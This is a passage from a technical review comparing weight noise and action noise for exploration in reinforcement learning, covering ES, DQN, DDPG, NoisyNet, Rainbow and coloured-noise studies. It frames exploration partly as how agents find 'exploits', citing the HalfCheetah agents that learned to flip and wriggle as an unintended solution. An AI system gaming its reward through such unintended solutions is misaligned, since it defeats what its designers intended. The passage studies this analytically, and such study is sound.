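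The experiments in the same paper fit the general pattern. Vemula and colleagues first treated handwritten digit recognition as a one-step task, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With a network of 21,840 weights, REINFORCE learned faster than a weight-space search. They then trained small linear policies on two simulated robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, for between 1 and 15 steps. Given the same amount of experience at each length, action noise did better at short lengths and weight noise at longer ones, and the trend continued up to 200 steps.

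These results have two limits when applied to exploits. First, the action-space algorithm in the proof changes only one randomly chosen action per rollout and otherwise follows the current policy, so it would never produce a sequence that needs ten deviations in one rollout. Second, a stationary point can be a poor policy. In the game of 20 squares, a deterministic agent that always moves left is at a stationary point, because a small change in its weight doesn't change its actions. The formulas therefore describe how quickly a method improves when nearby changes already affect the return, not how long it takes to find a distant reward.

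A task can also be easier than you would expect from the number of weights. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model that receives every input twice. It has twice as many weights, but the problem is no harder, and ES behaves as before if the designer halves the noise and the learning rate. Their Atari agents did slightly better with a larger network. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with billions of weights using 30 perturbed copies per update. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion weights needed at least 32 copies to keep improving late in training, while models with 1.5 and 3 billion did nearly as well with 16 as with 64.

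Extra weights still add noise to the update. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits an ES update into a useful part along the gradient and a sideways part at right angles to it. If the reward changes linearly with the weights, the useful part has an expected length of α, the learning rate, and the sideways part has a typical length of α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. With a million weights and 100 copies, the sideways part is about 100 times as long. Sideways movement doesn't affect the reward if the reward is linear, but where the reward curves downwards, it can undo the gain from the useful part.

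### How much of the best copy survives an update

When one copy in hundreds finds an exploit, how much its discovery counts depends on the scoring rule. If copies are scored by rank, from 0 to 1, the top copy counts about twice as much as the median copy, whether it won by one point or by a million.

Qiu and colleagues use z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each return lies above or below the average. If one of N copies succeeds and the others all tie, its z-score is √(N − 1) whatever the size of the reward, or about 5.4 for 30 copies. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that with two copies the scores are always 1 and −1, so normalisation erases the size of the difference.

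The older variant that Chrabaszcz and colleagues use gives more weight to the best perturbation. It averages the best 50 of 798 perturbations, weighting the one ranked i in proportion to log(50.5) − log(i). The best perturbation receives about 8% of the total weight, and the fiftieth receives 0.02%.

An 8% share can be enough to start a chain reaction. In the earlier network, a single weight w switches on a ready-made skill when it rises above zero. If w starts at −3σ, about one copy in 740 uses the skill. Assuming that every copy that uses it outscores all the others, and that noise in the remaining weights does no harm, training proceeds on average as follows.

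| Update | Distance of w below the switch | Copies expected to use the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0σ | 1 |
| 2 | 2.7σ | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 2.2σ | 12 |
| 4 | 0.8σ | about 175 |

After the fourth update, w is above zero and the unperturbed policy uses the skill too.

The first update is the most vulnerable to noise. The winner raises w by about 0.27σ, while the other 49 perturbations move it randomly by about 0.17σ. If all 798 copies were scored by rank, the winner's effect on w would be only about a fifth as large as the random effect of the rest. Noise could then easily outweigh a single success, and the method would need successes in many updates to make steady progress.

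However, following only the best copy does not always work best. Dailey and colleagues trained a language model on small Sudoku puzzles with 30 copies per update. In one version, they took only the best perturbation, shrank it to the size of a normal update and added it to the weights. The model improved, but clearly less than it did with the weighted average of all 30. During much of the normal training, every copy scored worse than the unperturbed model, yet the model kept improving because the differences among the bad scores still indicated which directions were better. This works when every copy solves some of the puzzles and the copies' scores differ by degrees. If an exploit gives the full reward or none, and only one copy has found it, the other 29 scores provide little information about how to reach it.

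### Exploits that work only at exact weights

ES searches for weights whose perturbed copies do well on average. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with the finite-difference method, which uses tiny changes to the weights to measure the slope of the reward at a single point.

They show the difference on simple landscapes with two weights. In one, the reward rises towards a peak, but a small area around the peak gives no reward, like the hole in a doughnut. With σ = 0.16, ES settles in the middle of the hole, where the unperturbed policy gets no reward but most of its perturbed copies land on the rewarding ring around it. With σ = 0.002, ES stops at the edge of the hole, as finite differences do. In another landscape, the reward increases along a path that steadily narrows. ES with σ = 0.12 gets stuck partway,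 because further along too many copies would fall off the path, while finite differences follow it to the end.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that the two estimates become the same as the number of copies grows, provided both methods use perturbations of the same size. Lehman and colleagues compare large perturbations with tiny ones, so the proof does not contradict their findings.

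The preference for robust weights also appears in a larger network. Lehman and colleagues trained policies with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using ES, a genetic algorithm and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method. All the policies scored about 6,000. They then perturbed each policy's weights 1,000 times with σ = 0.02 and compared the median score with the original. Across ten policies per method, those from ES kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The test used the same noise level as the ES training, so it shows robustness only to the kind of disturbance used in that training. It remained unclear whether such policies also cope better with other disturbances, such as changes in the surroundings.

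ES optimises the average score of its perturbed copies, which can be low for an exploit that works only at exact weights. Suppose an exploit scores 1,000 points but requires a particular weight to be within 0.1σ of the right value, while an ordinary strategy scores 100 points at any nearby weights. Even when ES is centred exactly on the exploit, only 8% of the copies perform it. If the rest score nothing, the average is 80 points, so ES favours the ordinary strategy. If ten weights have to be that exact, fewer than one copy in ten billion succeeds.

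When ES uses raw returns, a large enough reward can outweigh an exploit's fragility. If the exploit earned a million points, the 8% of copies that succeed would bring the average to about 80,000. Using ranks instead of raw returns removes most of that advantage. ES could also make an exploit less fragile by scaling up all the weights, so that noise of the same size has less effect. Salimans and colleagues limit this by shrinking the weights slightly at each update.

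Policy gradients have no such preference built in, because they never perturb the weights. They average over random actions, so they favour behaviour that still works after an occasional wrong action. If each of 18 required actions goes wrong 5% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds in about 40% of rollouts. But a policy gradient can reduce this noise by making the right actions almost certain, whereas σ stays fixed in the ES of Salimans and colleagues.

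Long exploits don't necessarily require exact weights. The skill that switches on whenever w is above zero may take hundreds of precise actions, yet it works over a wide range of w. Once w is 2σ above zero, about 98% of the copies use the skill, provided the noise in the other weights doesn't disrupt it, and there is little pressure on ES to move away from it.

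## Controlled comparisons in games and simulated robots

In tasks harder than a row of squares, only experiments can show whether lasting weight noise reaches distant rewards more often than action noise does. Plappert and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in 2017, and several later studies build on it.

The comparisons started from three existing learning methods. DQN normally explores by ε-greedy choice, taking a random action with probability ε instead of the one with the highest estimated return. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) handles continuous actions such as motor forces. It trains one network, the critic, to estimate future returns and adjusts a second network, the policy, to raise the critic's estimate. It normally explores by adding noise to each action. TRPO, the policy-gradient method, draws its actions from a normal distribution and learns the distribution's width.

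### Giving both agents the same amount of noise

The procedure for weight noise has three steps:

1. At the start of an episode, draw one Gaussian random number of size σ for each weight, add them to the weights, and keep the perturbed policy until the episode ends.
2. Apply layer normalisation between the perturbed layers, so that they can share one σ.
3. At regular intervals, measure how far the noise moves the policy's actions, and raise or lower σ by 1% to bring that distance closer to a target.

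For DDPG, the distance is the root-mean-square difference between the two policies' actions. Gaussian action noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 produces a distance of 0.2, so the target distance for the weight noise is also 0.2. If the weight noise produces a distance of only 0.15, raising the distance to 0.2 takes about 29 increases of 1% in σ.

For DQN, the researchers convert the network's outputs into probabilities and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The target is the divergence that ε-greedy choice would cause. With 18 possible actions, the target falls from 2.89 when ε is 1 to 0.10 when ε is 0.1, so both kinds of noise weaken on the same schedule.

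The match for DQN is looser, because the agent nearly always takes the most probable action instead of drawing its actions from these probabilities. Suppose a game has two buttons. A perturbation that changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 has a divergence of 0.12, yet the agent still presses the first button. A change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6 has a smaller divergence, 0.08, but makes the agent press the second.

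In both cases, the two kinds of noise are matched at the level of single steps. Over a whole episode, weight noise can still carry the agent further from its usual path because the deviations are related from one step to the next. The test is meant to detect this effect.

The perturbed policy only gathers experience. DQN and DDPG can learn from actions that another policy chose, so the program stores the perturbed agent's steps and trains the unperturbed network on them. TRPO can't do this, so it averages gradients calculated at the perturbed weights. All three methods still learn from individual steps, whereas ES uses weight noise both to explore and to calculate how to change the weights.

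### Chains of different lengths

The simplest test was the chain with a reward of 0.001 at the near end and 1 at the far end. Plappert and colleagues compared DQN with weight noise, DQN with ε-greedy choice, and bootstrapped DQN, which trains 20 sets of value estimates and follows one of them for each episode. They trained each agent on chains of different lengths, using three random seeds per length. They counted a chain as solved once the agent's policy, run without noise, earned the best possible return 100 times in a row, and they stopped training if this hadn't happened after 2,000 episodes.

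The ε-greedy agent failed completely on moderately long chains. This is unsurprising, since an agent choosing each move by a fair coin flip would need 2,048 games on average to make even 11 right moves in a row. Weight noise did clearly better than ε-greedy and also outperformed bootstrapped DQN, which needs more computation.

The agents' input also favoured weight noise. On square 5, the input was a list with the first five numbers set to 1 and the rest set to 0, so nearby squares had similar inputs. For a linear policy with this list as its features, the deviations on squares i and j have a correlation of √(i/j), where i is the smaller number. The correlation is 0.71 for squares 5 and 10 and 0.97 for squares 19 and 20. If each square had a separate input, the correlation would be zero. The real agents had two hidden layers, so these figures are only a guide. The chain also suits weight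 noise because the best action is the same on every square, a limitation that Plappert and colleagues acknowledge.

### Robots with frequent rewards

The researchers next tested DDPG on seven simulated robot tasks that give a reward at every step. They compared weight noise, independent action noise, action noise that drifts slowly (the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process) and no noise. They trained for a million steps and regularly tested the policies with the noise off.

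Weight noise had a clear advantage on HalfCheetah, a two-legged body that earns reward for moving forward. Agents with the other three settings soon learned to flip onto their backs and wriggle along, and they kept doing so. Agents with weight noise started the same way but kept trying other movements, stopped wriggling and earned significantly higher returns. Wriggling was presumably an unintended solution, so in this case weight noise helped agents abandon one.

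On the other six tasks, agents performed about equally well with weight noise, action noise or no noise, so these tasks can't be used to judge which kind of noise explores better. The designers had shaped the rewards to increase immediately with small improvements. A robot that gets slightly more reward for each small increase in speed can improve gradually from almost any starting behaviour, without having to find a long sequence of actions by chance.

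TRPO gave a similar picture, although on Walker2D, a walking robot, the returns varied less between seeds with weight noise.

### Robots with rare rewards

Plappert and colleagues used five tasks that give a reward only after significant progress, so that exploration would matter. Episodes lasted 500 steps, the action noise was three times as strong as before, and each setting had five seeds.

| Task | When the agent earns a reward | Result with DDPG |
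|---|---|---|
| SparseDoublePendulum | The pendulum is upright | Learned fairly quickly, even without noise |
| SparseCartpoleSwingup | The pole is above a set height | Learned only with weight noise |
| SparseMountainCar | The car has climbed the hill | Learned only with weight noise |
| SparseHalfCheetah | The robot has passed a set distance | Reward found, but no successful policy |
| SwimmerGather | The robot reaches a target (some targets carry a penalty) | Every setting failed |

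The second and third tasks are the study's best evidence that consistent deviations reach distant rewards more often. Agents with other kinds of noise, including drifting action noise, never found a reward in these tasks, so they had no rewards to learn from.

The mountain car also shows that weight noise can help even when the correct action changes. The car is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. It can do this by always pushing in the direction it is already moving, which a linear policy can achieve with a single large weight on the car's velocity. One draw of weight noise can therefore produce a series of well-timed pushes in both directions, while independent action noise would have to produce them one by one.

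On SparseHalfCheetah, the agents sometimes reached the reward, but DDPG didn't learn a reliable policy from those successes. On SwimmerGather, the agents failed whether the noise was in the weights or the actions, and whether or not it persisted over time.

The published curves show the median of five runs, which can be above zero if only three runs succeed. If three of five runs succeeded with weight noise and none of five succeeded with another kind of noise, the probability of all three successes falling in the weight-noise group by chance would be one in 12. If all five weight-noise runs succeeded, it would be one in 252. The claim that only weight noise solved these tasks is therefore stronger evidence that the two kinds of noise differ than of how much they differ.

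With TRPO, the researchers added weight noise on top of the policy's own action noise, and the agents learned more consistently on tasks with sparse rewards. Because the action noise was still present, this comparison doesn't show a benefit from replacing it with weight noise.

### Twenty-one Atari games

The researchers trained DQN on 21 Atari games for 40 million frames each, with three seeds per game. The version with weight noise had extra output layers for the policy, so they also trained an ε-greedy agent with the same extra layers to check whether the layers caused the improvement.

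*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* reports that weight noise often did better than action noise, especially on games that need consistent behaviour, such as the racing game Enduro and the road-crossing game Freeway, and did about as well on the rest. Learning also tended to start sooner with weight noise. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many traps and few rewards, both kinds of agent scored zero.

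These learning curves show the agents' scores with the exploration noise still on. For most of training, the ε-greedy agent took a random action 10% of the time. The agent with weight noise did so 1% of the time, because Plappert and colleagues added a little action noise to stop perturbed policies from getting stuck. Part of the difference in scores could therefore come from how much each kind of noise disrupts play, rather than from what the agents have learned.

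The researchers also tested the final policies with exploration off. Weight noise kept a large advantage on Enduro (1,672.5 against 1,094), but the advantage disappeared on Freeway (31.5 against 32). Across all 21 games, weight noise scored higher on 8, lower on 11 and the same on 2. Six of the 11 losses were smaller than 5%, while some gains were large, such as 1,310 against 250 on Frostbite.

Weight noise did not improve the final score on any of the seven Atari games classified as hard to explore because their rewards are sparse, although the argument about distant rewards would predict gains there. All seven were among the 21 games. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the classification.

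| Game with sparse rewards | DQN, ε-greedy | DQN, weight noise | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 32 | 31.5 | 31 |
| Gravitar | 300 | 250 | 805 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pitfall! | −73 | −100 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 133 | 100 | 100 |
| Solaris | 720 | 400 | 2,090 |
| Venture | 0 | 0 | 760 |

With three seeds per game, the small differences between the two DQN columns don't show that weight noise was worse, but the study also provides no evidence that it helped on these games. Four of the eight gains were on Alien, Amidar, Bank Heist and Frostbite, which are also classed as hard in the same classification but reward the player often.

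### Separating the noise from the learning rule

The last column of the table shows the ES results that Salimans and colleagues published after training on a billion frames per game. Plappert and colleagues report that DQN with weight noise outperformed ES on 15 of the 21 games with 25 times less data, but their table of scores shows 13 wins and 2 ties.

Both methods explore through weight noise, so this is mostly a comparison of their learning rules. The result for ordinary DQN supports this reading. With ε-greedy exploration, it also beat ES on 12 games and tied on 2, so changing the noise made little difference to how often DQN beat ES.

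On the sparse games, the ranking is partly reversed. ES scored higher than both DQN agents on Gravitar, Solaris and Venture, and it avoided the negative scores on Pitfall!. But DQN with weight noise did no better than ε-greedy DQN on these games, so the ES scores are not clear evidence that weight noise helps find distant rewards. ES also had 25 times as many frames and did not discount later rewards, and either difference could explain its higher scores.

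Plappert and colleagues conclude that weight noise is a useful alternative but doesn't guarantee better exploration, and they recommend testing it case by case.

### A retest with twenty seeds

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, repeated the DDPG comparison on two tasks with 20 seeds for each setting. They used so many because earlier work had shown that two groups of five runs of the same algorithm could differ by a statistically significant amount. To check that 20 was enough, they trained one agent 40 times and repeatedly compared random groups of 20 runs. The groups differed significantly in at most about 5% of comparisons.

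On HalfCheetah, weight noise again had a higher average final score than drifting action noise, at 4,961 against 3,596, with standard deviations of 1,288 and 1,102. With 20 runs in each group, the typical random error in the difference between the averages is about 380 points, so the gap of 1,365 is convincing. The error would be about 760 points with five runs per group and 980 with three. Even with a true gap this large, a study with three runs per group would rank the two methods in the wrong order about 8% of the time. For an Atari game where the scores differ by a few per cent, three seeds provide little evidence of which method is better.

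The retest also confirmed the problem with frequent rewards. After two million steps, agents without exploration noise did not differ significantly from those with action noise.

The second task, Continuous Mountain Car, tests discovery more directly. The car earns 100 points for reaching the top of the hill but gets a small penalty for the energy it uses whenever it accelerates. Until it finds the goal, it scores best by standing still. Colas and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of each method. The car reached the goal at least once within 50,000 steps in 42% of trials with weight noise and 22% with action noise.

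With so many trials, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. But the researchers matched the noise sizes less closely than the original study did, because they used settings from earlier benchmarks (0.2 for the weight noise and 0.3 for the action noise). Some of the advantage could come from the strength of the noise rather than from where it was added.

A third method, which ignored the reward while exploring, succeeded more often than the other two. This method, a goal exploration process, first runs policies with random weights, then perturbs those whose behaviour came closest to randomly chosen goals. It always reached the hilltop within the 50,000 steps, taking about 3,800 on average, and usually did so during the initial stage with random policies. The result was similar for a linear policy with two weights and a network with more than 4,000.

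Randomly chosen policies could therefore find the goal quite easily. DDPG often missed it because it was learning while it explored, and each update before the first success taught the car to move less. The noise had to get the car to the goal before these updates removed the movement needed to reach it. In the same way, learning can stop an agent from finding any exploit whose early steps reduce its reward.

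On HalfCheetah, Colas and colleagues also used the goal exploration process to collect varied experience before DDPG began learning. The final scores rose to 5,740 with weight noise and 4,521 with action noise. Weight noise still gave the higher score, so its benefit on this task wasn't limited to finding the first good examples.

### Noise that adapts to past rewards

Plappert and colleagues use noise of the same size in every direction. Karino and colleagues tried to improve on this by favouring directions that had led to higher returns. In their test problem, two weights started at (0, 0), and there was no reward until they came fairly close to the target, (3, 3).

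Noise that adapted only to past returns reached the target in 44 of 100 runs. When every return is zero, the returns don't show which directions are better, and the noise tends to shrink until exploration stops. Equal noise in all directions reached the target in all 100 runs, after about 4,600 steps. Using equal noise while the returns were similar and adaptive noise otherwise also succeeded in all 100 runs, after about 1,250 steps.

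In this problem, favouring certain directions sped up the search once some perturbations had earned a reward, but it couldn't help find the first rewarded perturbation. On simulated robots, the switching method was competitive with the original weight noise on standard tasks and did better on tasks with sparse rewards.

### Weight noise across the whole Atari suite

Ali Taïga and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing six exploration methods on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game and 200 million frames per run. Every agent used Rainbow, a stronger version of DQN that, among other changes, replays informative experiences more often and uses several steps of reward in each update. Four methods gave a bonus for novelty. The other two were ε-greedy choice and NoisyNet, which learns the size of its weight noise by gradient descent along with the weights.

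NoisyNet was the only method that clearly improved on ε-greedy across the suite. The researchers had tuned the bonus methods on Montezuma's Revenge but hadn't tuned NoisyNet for these games. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier workshop version of the paper, suggests one possible reason is that NoisyNet, unlike the bonus methods, leaves the game's own reward unchanged.

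After 10 million frames, NoisyNet outscored ε-greedy on only 18 of the 60 games, but by 200 million it was ahead on 44. This late advantage doesn't fit the idea that weight noise mainly helps agents find rewards sooner. The two methods also had different amounts of noise. The ε-greedy agent's rate of random actions fell to 1% within the first million frames, so NoisyNet may simply have explored more during the rest of training.

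The results on the seven games with sparse rewards were mixed after 200 million frames. The last column shows random network distillation (RND), one of the bonus methods.

| Game with sparse rewards | Rainbow, ε-greedy | Rainbow, NoisyNet | Rainbow, RND bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,338 | 1,246 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 2,435 | 5,199 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −16 | −2 |
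| Private Eye | 26,039 | 4,340 | 19,422 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 3,025 | 1,684 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,646 | 1,555 |

NoisyNet beat ε-greedy on four games and lost on three, including a large loss on Private Eye. Many of its biggest gains came on games that the classification lists as easy to explore, such as Asterix (42,993 against 17,337) and Demon Attack (48,635 against 19,737). An agent can score higher on those games without finding a long sequence of unrewarded actions.

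The classification also lists eight easy games under the heading "score exploit". NoisyNet outscored ε-greedy choice on seven of them, a proportion close to that for the whole suite. The scores alone don't show whether either agent used an exploit.

A better learning method seems to have mattered more than the choice of noise on some hard games. In the 2017 study, DQN scored zero on Venture with either kind of noise after 40 million frames, while Rainbow with ordinary ε-greedy exploration reached 1,460 after 50 million. The studies differ in other ways, but random actions were evidently enough to find rewards on Venture if the learner made good use of them. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that progress on the hard games may be due to better credit assignment rather than better exploration.

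This benchmark also does not test the effect of keeping the same noise for a whole episode. If the Rainbow agents redrew their noise before every action, as NoisyNet with DQN does, their gains could not come from that consistency.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) reports that, in earlier work on continuous control, weight noise held fixed for an episode consistently matched or outperformed action noise. In much of that work it only matched action noise, since many of the standard tasks need little exploration.

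*Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of problem, controlling a large population in which each member's situation depends on how the rest behave. On standard problems, weight noise and action noise performed comparably once the researchers had tuned the size of the weight noise. Weight noise was more sensitive to its size, because the effect of a weight change on the actions depends on the network. In some problems where the population also responds to the control rule itself, learning was slower with action noise.

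Noise can also go into the weights of an agent's model of its surroundings. *EVaDE* (2025) adds noisy layers to a learned model of a game's rewards and trains the policy with that model. On 12 randomly chosen Atari games, each of three types of noisy layer raised the average of the middle half of the scores. In Road Runner, the type of noise also affected how the agent played. Noise in the layer that represents interactions between objects led to a policy that lured the pursuing coyote into an obstacle, while another type led to a policy that kept well away from both the coyote and the obstacle.

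The most recent Atari comparison tested an agent that already had another source of consistent behaviour. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built an agent called Wayfarer that learns options, which are skills it can follow for many steps after a single decision. They trained one version with noisy layers and another with ε-greedy choice on ten difficult games, with three runs per game and 100 million frames per run. The version with noisy layers did better overall.

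In Wayfarer, a random ε-greedy choice can start an option and commit the agent to many steps of unnecessary behaviour. They suggest that noisy layers may have helped by avoiding some of these commitments, which would not require longer-lasting noise.

The other parts of an agent also affect how much noisy layers contribute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that in the original tests of Rainbow, removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning caused some of the largest drops in performance. The value of the remaining components, including noisy layers, depended more on the game and the test procedure.

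In Wayfarer, the options themselves raised the median score to about 2.5 times that of the version without them. In Private Eye, one option learned to take the player to a gun needed to solve the case. Reaching the gun takes about 600 correctly ordered decisions with ordinary actions. Lintunen and Machado trained that option with a separate reward for moving between parts of the game that are many steps apart, so the agent had a learning signal long before it earned the game's reward.

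## Experiments that separate persistence from the place of the noise

Most comparisons on games and simulated robots changed both where the noise was added and how long it lasted, so they can't show which difference matters. Other experiments added noise to the weights but redrew it constantly, or added persistent noise to the actions.

### NoisyNet and its redrawing rule

An ordinary linear layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs x by a weight matrix w and adds a list of numbers b, called biases. In NoisyNet, Fortunato and colleagues replace this with a noisy layer:

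y = (μʷ + σʷ ⊙ εʷ) x + μᵇ + σᵇ ⊙ εᵇ

Here ⊙ means elementwise multiplication, and the entries of ε are random numbers with mean 0. Training adjusts the means μ and the scales σ by gradient descent, so each weight has its own amount of noise, which training can reduce where it does harm.

A layer with 512 inputs and 18 outputs needs 9,234 random numbers per draw if each weight and bias gets its own. To save time, the versions based on DQN use factorised noise, which needs only 530, one for each input and one for each output. The noise for the weight between input i and output j is f(εᵢ)f(εⱼ), where f(x) is the square root of |x| with the sign of x.

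The researchers tested noisy layers in DQN, a dueling network and A3C. A dueling network is a variant of DQN that estimates separately how good a state is and how much better each action is than the others. A3C is a policy-gradient method that trains on short runs of steps from several copies of the agent at once. In DQN and the dueling network, noisy layers replaced ε-greedy choice. In A3C, they replaced the entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities spread out, but the agent still drew each action from those probabilities.

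All three agents redraw their noise after every training update. DQN and the dueling network update after each action, while A3C updates after each short run of steps.

Each agent played 57 Atari games, with three seeds per game. DQN and the dueling network trained for 200 million frames and A3C for 320 million. On the scale below, 0 is the score of random play and 100 is the score of a human player.

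| Agent | One draw lasts | Median score, usual exploration | Median score, noisy layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | One action | 83 | 123 |
| Dueling network | One action | 132 | 172 |
| A3C | A short run of steps | 80 | 94 |

The paper's text gives the gains as 18 to 48 percentage points, but those figures are relative increases. The medians rose by 40, 40 and 14 percentage points.

The two agents that gained the most redraw their noise before every action, so persistence can't explain their gains.

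Longer-lasting noise also showed no advantage on the seven Atari games with sparse rewards. With noisy layers, DQN scored higher on five games and lower on one, although two of the gains were a single point. A3C scored higher on one and lower on four.

Two of A3C's results fit the idea that persistence helps. On Freeway and Enduro, the games that Plappert and colleagues single out as needing consistent behaviour, it scored 0 without noisy layers and averaged 18 and 300 with them. However, the standard deviation on Enduro was 424, which is what three runs scoring 900, 0 and 0 would give.

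Fortunato and colleagues did not train a DQN agent that kept the same noise for a whole episode. Training one would have shown directly whether persistence adds anything to noisy layers.

### Other explanations for NoisyNet's gains

One possible explanation is that noisy value estimates lead to less harmful deviations than ε-greedy choice. Suppose an agent estimates the returns of three actions as 10, 9.9 and 2, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each estimate. The agent then prefers the second action to the first about 24% of the time, but it almost never takes the third. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 takes the third action in one step out of 30, however bad it is. In a game where one wrong move ends the episode, this difference could matter a lot, even though the noise is independent at each step.

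An agent with noisy weights can also learn how much noise to use, whereas an ε-greedy agent follows the same fixed schedule in every game. Fortunato and colleagues tracked the average σ in five games. It fell in the last layer in all five, but in the layer before, it fell in two games and rose in three, so the agents did not just learn to switch the noise off.

Noisy layers also affect training. The agent calculates its updates with noisy weights, which may improve its value estimates regardless of how it explores. Fortunato and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate this effect from the effect on exploration.

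The scoring may also have contributed. For each game, the researchers used the best score a run reached at any point in training, which favours agents whose scores fluctuate.

### Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise

The opposite experiment keeps the noise in the actions and makes it last. In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the agent adds nₜ to its action at step t and updates it by the rule

nₜ = (1 − κ) nₜ₋₁ + s ξₜ

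where ξₜ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number κ sets how quickly the noise forgets its past. Draws k steps apart have a correlation of (1 − κ)ᵏ, so with κ = 0.15 the correlation is 0.85 between neighbouring steps and 0.2 at a distance of ten.

Each step adds new noise with standard deviation s and carries over part of the earlier noise, so the standard deviation of n grows larger than s. With κ = 0.15, it settles at about 1.9s. A researcher who sets s to the standard deviation of the independent noise in the other group therefore makes the noise stronger as well as longer-lasting.

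Lasting noise can help at one stage of a task and do damage at another. *Latent Telepathy* (2026), a study of cooperating robots, tested noise with a memory of about 30 steps in a task where the choice between corridors falls within the first 40 of 600 steps. When the noise was restricted to those 40 steps and to sideways movement, coverage of the alternatives was 0.22 and the success rate stayed at 0.51. When the noise continued for the whole episode, coverage was only 0.12 and success fell to 0.10.

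The same study found that reaching an alternative was not enough for the policy to learn it by policy gradient. The 560 steps outside the window contribute about 14 times as much to the gradient as the 40 steps inside it. Making the noise inside the window stronger worsens the imbalance, because the gradient from each action shrinks as the noise grows. With boosted noise, the robots' success rate through the alternative corridor was 0.19 to 0.26 up to training iteration 28. By iteration 80 it had dropped to between 0.00 and 0.06, although the boosted noise was still 3.6 times as strong as the policy's own.

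### Pink noise and other colours

Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise has a single typical duration, which the designer has to guess. Coloured noise mixes many durations. Any noise sequence is a sum of waves of different frequencies f, and in coloured noise the average power at each frequency is proportional to

1 / f^β

White noise, the usual independent kind, has β = 0, so all frequencies are equally strong. Red noise has β = 2, so slow waves dominate and the noise drifts like a random walk. Pink noise has β = 1, so waves lasting 200 to 400 steps have as much total power as waves lasting 2 to 4 steps.

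The colour of the noise determines how far the agent drifts. If an episode becomes 100 times longer, the sum of the deviations typically grows about 32-fold with β = 0.5, compared with 10-fold for white noise and 100-fold for noise drawn once and kept for the whole episode. Researchers have also tried drawing the noise once in language models, by adding a fixed random bias to the outputs.

*Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that pink noise did significantly better than white noise, Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise and other alternatives on a wide range of continuous control tasks. Its experiments used MPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), which, like DQN and DDPG, are off-policy methods, meaning they can learn from another policy's actions. According to *Fade to... Red?* (2026), pink noise also matched an oracle that picked the best constant colour for each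 task. That would make it a good default when the designer doesn't know how long deviations need to last.

The case is harder for on-policy methods, which assume that their data come from the current policy. Hollenstein, Martius and Piater (2023), in *Colored Noise in PPO*, tested Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO normally computes an action as

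aₜ = μₜ + σₜ εₜ

where the network supplies the mean μₜ and the width σₜ, and εₜ is white noise. The researchers replaced the white noise with coloured noise. At any single step, εₜ still has the same normal distribution as before, and only its relation to other steps changes. The experiment therefore varies persistence while keeping the place and the nominal strength of the noise fixed.

They trained agents on 16 tasks with eight colours of noise, eight numbers of parallel environments and 20 seeds for each combination, which made 20,480 runs. Each run lasted about two million steps. Its score was the average return over all of training, so an agent that learned early scored higher.

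Averaged over all tasks, β = 0.5 did best and was significantly better than white noise. It was statistically comparable to the best colour on 11 of the 16 tasks, while white noise was comparable on 8 and pink noise on 7. Persistent noise therefore helps policy gradients too, even when it is added only to the actions, but moderate persistence works better than strong persistence.

The best noise colour varied widely between tasks. White noise worked best on six, while β = 1.25 worked best on Mountain Car, where the car has to build up momentum. In a U-shaped maze, a simple moving point learned best with red noise, but an ant-like robot and a swimming robot in a maze of the same shape learned best with white noise. All three had the same distant goal, so distance alone can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a lasting push moves the point steadily in one direction, whereas one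 on an ant's joint mostly interferes with its walking.

Hollenstein and colleagues also found that stronger correlation became more useful as agents collected more data per update, which they suggest may be why off-policy methods work better with pink noise. They also suggest that PPO works better with weaker correlation because lasting noise takes the agent to states that its undisturbed policy would rarely visit, so the data match the policy less well.

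A higher score with coloured noise does not prove that the agent explored better. *Pink Noise LQR* studies a simplified control problem with linear motion and quadratic costs, where exact solutions exist. The colour of the noise changes both the expected cost and which policy is optimal. An agent trained under pink noise may therefore learn different behaviour because it must cope with different disturbances, even if it discovers nothing new.

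Some recent work changes the colour of the noise during training. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) proposes a schedule modelled on how infants' movements develop. *Fade to... Red?* cautions that a particular colour schedule may be no better than other ways of varying exploration during training.

### Repeating one random action

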